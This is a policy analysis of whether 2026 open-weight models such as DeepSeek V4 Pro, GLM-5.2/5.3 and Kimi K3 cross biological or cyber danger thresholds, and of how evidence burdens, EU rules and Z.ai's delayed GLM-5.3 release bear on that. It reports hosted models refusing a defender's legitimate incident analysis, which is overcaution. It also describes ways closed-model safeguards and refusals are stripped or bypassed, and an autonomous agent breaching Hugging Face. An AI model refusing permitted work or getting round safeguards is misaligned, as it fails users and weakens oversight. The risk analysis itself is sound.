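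A lag in months also doesn't show whether a model is over a threshold. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview brought unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match those two between August and November. UK AISI declines to make that forecast because its results don't show whether open models will repeat the jumps.

### What the developers have said about thresholds

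Of the four companies, Z.ai has done the most to publicly link a model's abilities to a decision about its release, though only for cyber abilities. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the model. CAISI adds that Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

Two months later, Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay implies that Z.ai considers some level of cyber ability too high for immediate release. But Z.ai acted on a finished model and had not said beforehand what level would require which safeguards, so this is not a threshold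 in OpenAI's sense. The delay also doesn't show how Z.ai would handle biological capabilities.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba has set a biological threshold for its current models. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published danger tests of eight developers, including DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max) but not Moonshot. These are older models, so anything published about them would need updating for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. Alibaba also launched Qwen3-Max as a hosted service without publishing the weights, so a safety case for it could rely on filters that wouldn't protect Alibaba's open models.

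Chinese law doesn't clearly require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cyber or biology. A DeepSeek model could comply with such rules without ever being tested for whether it helps novices make weapons.

Chinese researchers have proposed thresholds that do address such misuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates a 2025 assessment that covered seven areas, including cyber offence and biological and chemical risks. That assessment set "red lines" for each area and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Such a scheme would be somewhat easier to apply to a Chinese company's model than Anthropic's policy, since it was designed to compare models from many developers. The Chinese developers would still have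 to adopt it, or at least respond to its findings, before it could affect a release.

### The strongest conclusion for each model

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5 overall, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as High capability in biology. But OpenAI applied that label as a precaution, and CAISI's comparison had no separate biology score, so overall similarity alone would justify only a demand for testing.

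The virology score strengthens the case because it gives no sign of a gap in V4 Pro's knowledge. The published evidence therefore does not rule out that V4 Pro is over a threshold like OpenAI's. This conclusion is provisional because it is not yet known how V4 Pro compares with GPT-5 in biology under equal conditions. DeepSeek could overturn it by showing that a version that doesn't refuse requests and has search tools falls well short of GPT-5, or by documenting an effective filter on the training data.

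The case for GLM-5.2 is somewhat better, since SaferAI compared it with closed models in biology itself. One of those models was Opus 4.7, and Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 crossed CB-1. A model a few months behind it could be on either side of that threshold. Until someone tests GLM-5.3 in biology, it should be given the same verdict as GLM-5.2, for the same reason that Anthropic extended Opus 4's status to Opus 4.1. If anything, the presumption is safer for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai built it directly on GLM-5.2's weights.

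The biological argument for Kimi K3 relies on its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. K3 is generally stronger than K2.6 and scored the same in virology. The comparison with GPT-5 is again based on general capability, so the verdict on K3 is as provisional as the one on V4 Pro.

There is less reason to designate DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, all from 2025, as crossing any danger threshold, because OpenAI placed o3, the most comparable closed model, below High. But OpenAI's clearance of gpt-oss doesn't cover them. Later Qwen models need their own biology tests, because Alibaba may have changed the training data since.

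No model in the table has evidence for the strongest claim, that it crosses a biological threshold.

| Open-weight model | Nearest closed reference | Domain compared | How the developer classified the reference | Strongest conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | o3, by way of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Biology | Below High | Someone must test it before anyone calls it safe |
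| Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | General ability, with lower cyber scores | ASL-3 as a precaution | Someone must test it before anyone calls it safe |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | General ability; direct biological comparison still to be established | GPT-5 Thinking treated as High | Crossing cannot be ruled out, provisionally |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Narrow cyber tasks | No cyber threshold | Someone must test it against a stated cyber threshold |
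| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7, a few months ahead | Biology | Anthropic not confident either way about CB-1 | Crossing cannot be ruled out |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | Narrow cyber tasks | High as a precaution; no cyber threshold | Crossing OpenAI's cyber threshold cannot be ruled out |
| GLM-5.3 | The same as GLM-5.2, from which Z.ai trained it | Biology, by inference | The same as for GLM-5.2 | Crossing cannot be ruled out, provisionally |
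| Kimi K3 | GPT-5, by way of Kimi K2.6 | General ability | GPT-5 Thinking treated as High | Crossing cannot be ruled out, provisionally |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5, somewhat ahead | Cyber | High | Crossing OpenAI's cyber threshold cannot be ruled out |

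## Whether open release lowers the threshold or adds little risk

Nobody can rule out that several open models from 2026 cross a threshold at which a closed developer added safeguards. People disagree about how open release should affect that judgment. Some argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody controls who uses it. Others would judge an open model less strictly than an equally capable closed one if it only matches what people can already download, because it then adds hardly any danger.

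### A lower bar for open weights

Z.ai, an open-weight developer, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed model. They compare the open model as released to the closed model as deployed, including its refusals and monitoring.

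Part of Tse and colleagues' reasoning is that copies of an open model run where the developer can't see them, without the developer's filters. They also consider who gets the model, distinguishing ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like the original developer's. A hosted service can admit some of these groups and exclude others, but an open release reaches all of them at once. These groups also help each other. A professional team can strip out the refusals and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download a model they couldn't have modified themselves.

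The framework doesn't specify how much lower the bar should be, but it recommends an overall judgement of whether the model's ability, users and uses together exceed what society can withstand. A model that is over the threshold today could therefore fall below it in a few years, for instance if all suppliers of synthetic DNA start screening their orders.

For their 2025 decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI tested helpful-only versions of their models, so refusals did not count in the closed models' favor. The loss of safeguards is therefore no reason to set a lower threshold for open models. Open models still differ from closed ones because someone may train them further and make them more capable, and because many more people can use them without restrictions.

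Evaluators can account for further training by measuring its effect, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend assessing an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. But an evaluator who does this and also lowers the danger threshold because people can modify the model counts the same danger twice.

After a worst-case test, the main remaining difference between open and closed release is the number of people with access. Wider access increases the expected harm but not the model's ability, so it could put a model over Google's threshold, which refers to expected harm, but not over OpenAI's High threshold, which is based on what the model could do for a novice.

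### How much exposure adds

For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues put numbers on this difference, using their multipliers for forms of release such as public access through a programming interface (API). For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they get the following:

| Form of release | Multiplier | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
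| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

The ranges reflect different kinds of attacker. Vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled attackers, but a state agency can pose as a legitimate customer. Compared with vetted access, open weights therefore multiply the harm from low-skilled attackers by 2,000 and the harm from the most capable state attackers by about 22. Compared with a filtered API, open weights multiply harm by only 3 to 4.

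Expected harm is a model's harm potential, meaning the harm it would do under ordinary public access, times a multiplier that depends on how it is released. Suppose, for illustration, that the multiplier is 0.1 for a closed model with safeguards and 3 for open weights. A closed model with a harm potential of 30 would then have the same expected harm as an open model with a harm potential of 1 (0.1 × 30 = 3 × 1), so the open model would reach the same danger threshold with one thirtieth of the harm potential.

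A model with one thirtieth of another's harm potential can have more than one thirtieth of its ability. If an attack has five stages, and one model gets a user through each stage half as often as another, the user's overall chance of success is 1/32 as high. A moderate shortfall at every stage could therefore offset the whole difference in exposure, but a slightly smaller one would not.

With Anterola and colleagues' own figures for a filtered API, the open model would need about a quarter of the closed model's harm potential, not a thirtieth.

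### The case that one more release changes little

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues also accept this idea, writing that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. OpenAI uses the concept in its Preparedness Framework too. According to Anterola and colleagues, its risk assessment depends partly on what other developers do. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss.

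Open release can add little risk even when the exposure multiplier is high. Suppose a new open model has a harm potential of 100 and the multiplier for open weights is 2, so its expected harm is 200. If people can already download a model with a harm potential of 95, the expected harm is already 190, and the new release adds only 10. The developer can fairly say that withholding the model would prevent very little harm. But the availability of a similar model doesn't make the new one less capable, so it can't show that the new model is below a capability threshold.

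Equal scores also don't establish that a new model is "no better than existing models." If the existing model can help with six of ten necessary tasks and the new one with a different set of six, a person who downloads both may get help with all ten.

The effect of open release also depends on the hardware a model needs. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, while the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. An open model that matched Kimi K3 and fitted on a laptop would let far more people use Kimi K3's abilities privately, even though it added no new ones.

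### A baseline that nobody has tested

Matching an existing model is evidence of safety only if someone has tested that model and found it safe, yet the marginal argument is often used to reassure without such tests. OpenAI never maliciously fine-tuned the rivals it compared with gpt-oss, and the leading Chinese models of 2026 have had few published biology tests. If the existing models are dangerous, a small marginal risk means only that most of the danger was there before the new release. Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so even the claim of a small difference is often untested.

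Their framework shows how a moving baseline can fail. It recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. An open model that only matched Claude Opus 4 would now be well below the best closed models and qualify for the lighter checks, although Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 and a novice could do as much with such a model today as then. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's call for a lower threshold.

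Wallace and colleagues warned in the gpt-oss study that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, and Tse and colleagues make the same point, citing Bengio and colleagues. If each release raises the risk by 10% over the last, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 and twenty by about 6.7, yet each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 10%. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline only goes up.

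A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the tenth release would show the whole increase. A developer can use the fixed baseline to assess what its model is capable of and the moving one to estimate what withholding the model would achieve.

A developer may be right that it can't control its rivals and that holding back alone would accomplish little. But ten developers who all reason this way can together produce a large risk that none of them would have accepted as a single step. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" for this reason. A regulator, or developers acting under an industry agreement, should therefore assess the total risk.

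### Doubts about the lower bar

The exposure multipliers are guesses. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and say that real values would require measurements of how often people evade identity checks, get around filters or steal weights. The multipliers also cover only cyber attacks. A multiplier for biology would have to reflect how many novices would try to make a weapon, how many of them would use an open model, and how many of those a closed model's filters would otherwise have stopped.

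Safeguards on closed models also fail. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's refusals through the developer's fine-tuning service. Commey adds that people can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train a new model on a hosted model's outputs. Anthropic left its blocking classifiers off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. If failures like these raised the invented multiplier for safeguarded access from 0.1 to 0.5, the open model would be equally dangerous with one sixth of the closed model's harm potential, instead of one thirtieth.

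Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion a year in damage, but this main estimate leaves out how open models help defenders. About 73% of the damage comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and ordinary malware, where they believe defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented half of the damage from these crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion a year.

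An incident in July 2026 shows how open models can help defenders. According to Commey, an autonomous agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one company's account, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much difference the open model made.

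Defenders probably gain less from open models in biology than in cybersecurity. Someone protecting a network can use the same model as an attacker to find the same flaw and repair it. Protection against an outbreak depends on vaccines, surveillance and the screening of DNA orders, which a model that explains laboratory work to a novice improves much less directly.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey built a mathematical model of the choice between withholding and release. It starts from the observation that withholding a model only delays people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, measured per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Release at the start therefore raises the group's expected ability at that time by

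*q* × e^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group.

Commey's illustrative starting values for λ, the rate at which users find substitutes for a withheld model, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release has added 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, because more attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Withholding a model can therefore leave defenders at a disadvantage when attackers find substitutes faster.

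But the biological thresholds concern novices, who resemble the model's third group, opportunistic attackers. They have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly all of the released model's usefulness. Commey's argument that withholding mostly delays defenders is therefore weakest for the novices OpenAI's High threshold describes. It is stronger if an equally capable model is already open, since novices can then find a substitute too.

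The full model also includes economic benefits, casual misuse and losses that nobody can reverse. Commey compared four policies, first at the starting values and then in 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs:

| Policy | Welfare at the starting values | Combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
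| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, hosted access does best in 32.3% of combinations and open weights with default safeguards in 33.4%. The level of casual misuse also has a large effect. Hosted access does best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the casual misuse range and 38.2% in the highest quarter.

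Default safeguards do well partly because the starting values set the share of casual misuse they deter at 62%, even though skilled people can remove them. That figure is optimistic if someone soon publishes a version of the model without the safeguards, as Tse and colleagues expect.

Giving defenders the model first helps only if they finish their protections before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders complete this work at rate μ and have a head start of τ years, the chance of success is

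μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is now the attackers' rate. With Commey's starting value of 2.5 for μ, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. A two-week one, the length of Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3, works about 9% of the time. Real defenders may be faster or slower, but a short delay does little unless they can act within it.

Commey's model can't determine whether releasing an AI model that helps novices make biological weapons would be worthwhile, because it takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input instead of estimating it.

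### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open models above the novice threshold would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards. If closed models' safeguards often fail, open release is responsible for fewer of those deaths.

Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of much deadlier outbreaks. He was very uncertain about the figure, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately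 competent people would try, or whether one publicised attack would inspire others. He believed relevant experts had similar estimates.

The 100,000 deaths are the yearly toll from having any such models openly available, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to each release. The first open model over the threshold would account for most of the deaths, and an equally capable one released a month later would add few. The argument that another release adds little risk therefore fails for the first such model, and without better biology tests nobody can tell whether that model is already out.

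Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, Greenblatt put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large, so on those grounds alone he considered release harmful. He still thought the total benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because open weights let outside researchers retrain models and study their internal workings. He expected this to reduce a larger danger, that people could lose control of far more powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

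With a world population of 8 billion, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Reducing that number by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset one year of the estimated deaths from open models. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open models reduce the larger danger at all. If they increase it by the same proportion, they add another 100,000 expected deaths, which doubles the one-year estimate. He acknowledged that open models could also speed up the development of more powerful AI.

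One reply to Greenblatt was that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing only small models, which will reach the novice threshold later. Greenblatt thought the case for openness would weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He also expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly accelerate AI research, or could spread and survive on their own.

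He thought there was probably a net benefit at the novice level, but he still considered it aggressive for a company to publish a model with a reasonable chance of being over the threshold unless an impartial and legitimate outside body had made the decision.

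## What to presume, and what evidence would rebut it

Nobody has shown that an open model crosses a biological threshold, or published evidence that rules this out for the strongest open models. Developers still have to decide whether to release their weights, and a presumption can settle what they should do in the meantime.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that people act on until someone produces evidence of a stated kind against it, whereas a finding is a conclusion that the evidence supports. For example, courts in many countries treat a person as dead after a long unexplained absence, even though nobody has found a body, and stop if the person turns up. A presumption that an open model is dangerous would likewise govern what people do with the model without being a finding that it is dangerous.

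### Three rules and who carries the burden

Suppose an open model matches, on biology tests with refusals removed, a closed model whose developer has put it under stricter safeguards as a precaution. Three rules could apply to the open model, and each would require different work from the open model's developer, platforms that host weights, such as Hugging Face, and government evaluators.

| Rule | Developer | Hosting platform | Government evaluator |
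|---|---|---|---|
| Presume that the model crosses the threshold | Must show that it doesn't before publishing | Refuses the weights until then | Judges the developer's evidence |
| Presume nothing | May publish | Hosts the weights unless someone shows danger | Must find the evidence of danger |
| Presume only that the developer owes a rule-out | Must make a serious attempt at one before publishing | Checks that a test report exists | Supplies private tests and checks the results |

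Without a presumption, the burden falls on whoever acts last. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a month after Z.ai had released the weights, so a finding of danger could not have undone the release. The evidence might also not have prompted any action. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have described restricting open release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for escalating to it.

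Presuming that the model crosses the threshold solves the timing problem, but it classifies the model as over the threshold while that is still in doubt. Anthropic never found that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it would be odd to conclude that a Moonshot model has crossed it because it resembles Opus 4.

Like a presumption that the model crosses the threshold, a duty to try to rule this out applies before release, but the duty leaves the model's status unknown. The two rules differ most when a developer tests seriously and gets inconclusive results. The presumption keeps the model classified as dangerous, while the duty requires someone to weigh the remaining probability that it crosses the threshold against the downsides of restricting it and of releasing it.

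One objection is that the duty could amount to a ban. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning of February 2026 that clearly ruling out its next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes, "may soon be difficult or impossible". If Anthropic can't do this with full access to its own model, a smaller developer is unlikely to manage it. The duty is therefore reasonable only if it specifies how much evidence is enough.

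Platforms can't carry much of the burden under any of the rules. They can ask for a test report when a developer first uploads a model, but Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original often disappear when users upload modified versions.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose the reference model has a 50% chance of being over the threshold. Suppose also that the open model is over it with probability 0.8 if the reference model is, and with probability 0.05 if the reference model is not. The open model's chance of being over is then

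0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.425, or 42.5%.

Let *P* be this chance, C1 the cost of wrongly restricting a model that is below the threshold, and C2 the cost of wrongly releasing one that is over it. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × C1, and releasing has an expected cost of *P* × C2. Restricting is therefore the better choice when

*P* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If C2 is 20 times C1, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 5%, and a model at 42.5% is far above it. Restricting that model makes sense whenever a wrong release is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong restriction.

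The result changes with the inputs as follows:

| Change to the example | Open model's chance of being over |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| The reference model's chance is 35%, Greenblatt's figure for o3 | 31.3% |
| The reference model's chance is 10% | 12.5% |
| Parity is looser, with 0.4 in place of 0.8 | 22.5% |
| The open model is more likely to be dangerous on its own account, with 0.20 in place of 0.05 | 50.0% |
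| The reference model is certainly below the threshold | 5.0% |

All of these are above the exact cutoff of 4.8%. With these numbers, the rule would restrict the open model even if Anthropic proved that the reference model was harmless, so the comparison between the two models has no effect on the decision, which depends entirely on the 0.05. The comparison matters more if C2 is only five times C1. The cutoff is then about 17%, so the rule restricts the open model when the reference model's chance is 35% and allows release when that chance is 10%.

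Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The reference model's chance is a judgement. To estimate the 0.8 and the 0.05 from data, researchers would need many pairs of models classified on good evidence, and they don't have even one. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini showed only that one pair had similar scores. Greenblatt's estimate of yearly deaths doesn't give the harm from a single release.

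C2 also depends on marginal risk. If an existing open model already causes 95% of the harm, C2 falls from 20 times C1 to the same size as C1. The cutoff rises to 50%, so releasing the model becomes the better choice even though *P* is still 42.5%.

Although the inputs are guesses, the calculation gives a standard of proof. A 42.5% chance that the model is over the threshold is odds of about 0.74 to 1, and the cutoff is odds of 0.05 to 1. To rebut the presumption, evidence therefore has to be about 15 times as likely to come from a model below the threshold as from one over it. With the invented figures used earlier for virology tests, failing to beat the experts is only four times as likely for a model below the threshold, so it would lower the chance from 42.5% to about 16%. Two such results would be enough if they were independent, but two virology exams largely measure the same thing.

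### What could rebut the presumption

The easiest evidence to gather comes from testing the open model and the reference model in the relevant domain, using helpful-only versions of both, which don't refuse requests. The evaluator gives them the same private questions and tools. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a severe risk. If the open model does clearly worse, that would undermine the claim of parity on which the presumption rests. But leading open models already beat experts on virology questions, so many of them won't do clearly worse than the reference model. The tests also don't measure what an open model could do after further training.

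Worst-case training by the evaluator addresses that gap. Tse and colleagues say developers should treat this training as necessary before an open release, and that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states. The training is expensive. OpenAI assumed an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and few outside evaluators have comparable training methods. An evaluator also can't test every way of modifying a model, because people can prune it, merge it with another or edit its weights directly.

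Such a result can go out of date quickly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, the test of exploit development, from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. Someone who had judged GLM-5.2 to be below the cyber danger threshold by testing only the released version would have badly underestimated what a well-resourced group could do with its weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retest whenever the training, tools or form of release changes materially.

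A developer could instead show that the model lacks hazardous knowledge and that retraining doesn't easily restore it. *Deep Ignorance* did this for small models by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. The retraining test takes fairly little compute, but a developer that didn't filter its data would have to train a new model to use this approach. Removing knowledge from a finished model is much less reliable. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have broken leading removal methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even successful filtering doesn't prevent a model from using hazardous text that someone supplies later.

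A human uplift trial would provide the most direct evidence, but it would also be the most expensive option. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 6.6% of the people without language models finished the core sequence. At that rate, if a model made no difference, a trial would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 95% confidence. The groups would be six times the size of those in the original eight-week trial. Easier tasks would require fewer people but would resemble the threat less. The result would also apply only to the version of the model tested and to the kind of people who took part.

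It is sensible to run the domain tests first, then repeat them after worst-case training. If the model falls far short in both rounds, that result probably comes closest to the required factor of 15 without a human trial. In the example, restricting without further evidence has an expected cost of 0.575 × C1, so even a perfect test is worth running only if it costs less than that. Testing is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for models whose open release would bring large benefits.

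### How the EU's code treats similar models

The EU has a written rule for drawing conclusions about one model from a similar one, but developers can use it only to infer that a model is safe. The rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the European Commission describes as a small number.

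Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to one particular risk. It first needs a safe reference model that meets these conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The provider has sufficient insight into its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the provider's own models and for any model where the provider has everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters.
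- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet conditions of its own:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- Its scores on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
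- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The provider also has to allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. In return, it does not have to arrange independent external evaluations or give outside evaluators free access to the model. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the provider does not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report.

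An open release could meet these conditions in a few cases. The best candidate for a reference model is the developer's own earlier open model. Z.ai could perhaps rely on GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3's biological risk if it had fully assessed GLM-5.2 and run the same biology benchmarks on both. It could not do so for cyber risk, because its own scores on one test more than doubled between the two models. A developer could not easily use its own hosted model as the reference, since publishing the weights removes the filters and monitoring, and the code lists the release strategy as a possible source of risk. DeepSeek could not use GPT-5, because it has neither that model's parameters nor OpenAI's confidential test results.

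The rule also works poorly for releases that nobody can reverse. If a reference model loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. During that time, a provider can restrict a hosted model but can't recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The code also exempts a provider from protecting a model's weights from theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. This makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. But the wording leaves open whether the provider's model must be inferior in every domain, and a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in virology.

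The AI Act comes nearest to a presumption of danger. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can contest this. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter stress that the legal definition concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Matching the frontier can therefore bring extra duties to assess and reduce risks, but the Act doesn't presume that the model could help someone make a weapon. Its approach is therefore closest to the rule that the developer must rule out the danger.

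Training computation is a crude proxy for parity. The chairs warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the limit, many of them well behind the frontier. The limit could also miss gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI considered it necessary to test for catastrophic misuse before release. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for the model, which comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. This rough estimate is below the limit, so the presumption would not apply.

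Government institutes have published model comparisons without classifying the models by danger. CAISI, for example, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but did not say whether it crossed a danger threshold.

### Release tiers in Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework

Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. For a model that exceeds them, they recommend the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit before release, followed by continuous monitoring. For a model at parity, they recommend standardised evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance. For models well below the frontier, they recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. A model at parity would therefore be tested more than one that clearly lags, but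 the third-party audit is specified only for models that exceed the best closed ones. They also say more generally that giving auditors full access before release can help reveal flaws.

The results of the assessment then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided that the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages or restrict access, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release. This is close to a duty to attempt a rule-out, because similarity to closed models determines how thoroughly the developer must assess the model, while its release options depend on the evidence.

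GLM-5.3's results show how hard it can be to choose a tier. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's leading model. With 1,507 tasks, a 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's model 78.0%. By Z.ai's own figures, then, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's model at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. A cautious developer would apply the tier implied by the model's strongest result.

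Even the tie may be misleading, because the sources seem to disagree about which closed model scored 83.8%. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, attribute the score to Mythos 5, which runs without cybersecurity safeguards. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which suggests the safeguarded version that can hand requests to another model. If the card is right, safeguards may have lowered the closed model's score.

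### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Paying customers could also use the model before the weights came out, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month. The weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash were available from 27 August and those of the full model from 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

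Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later co-wrote the framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer. Z.ai competes partly on fast open releases, so the delay was real restraint, and it gave defenders some time.

What Z.ai learned from the delay is much less clear. The model card gives cyber scores and describes how Z.ai obtained them, but it contains no results from the two-week evaluation and no biology or chemistry tests. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) cautions that the published results come from Z.ai and are not an independent certification.

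Some of the announced safeguards also depended on Z.ai's control of the model. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and people can train it away. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. If the published weights contain the same abilities, Z.ai can't enforce that limit on anyone who runs a modified copy. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model.

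The licence places a small part of the burden on hosting companies. A company that offers models as a service and has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before it uses GLM-5.3 commercially. Smaller hosts and private users need no review. Hardware is a more practical barrier, since even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. KIberblick points out that anyone who can afford suitable hardware could also pay for access to a hosted model, but nobody can cut off a user who runs a private copy.

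A duty to try to rule out dangerous capabilities would have required Z.ai to name a level of cyber ability that called for more than a delay, publish at least a summary of what its partners found, and either run a biology test or explain why GLM-5.2's results still applied. Z.ai released the weights ten business days after the announcement, which is half the time the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations, although it may have started testing earlier.
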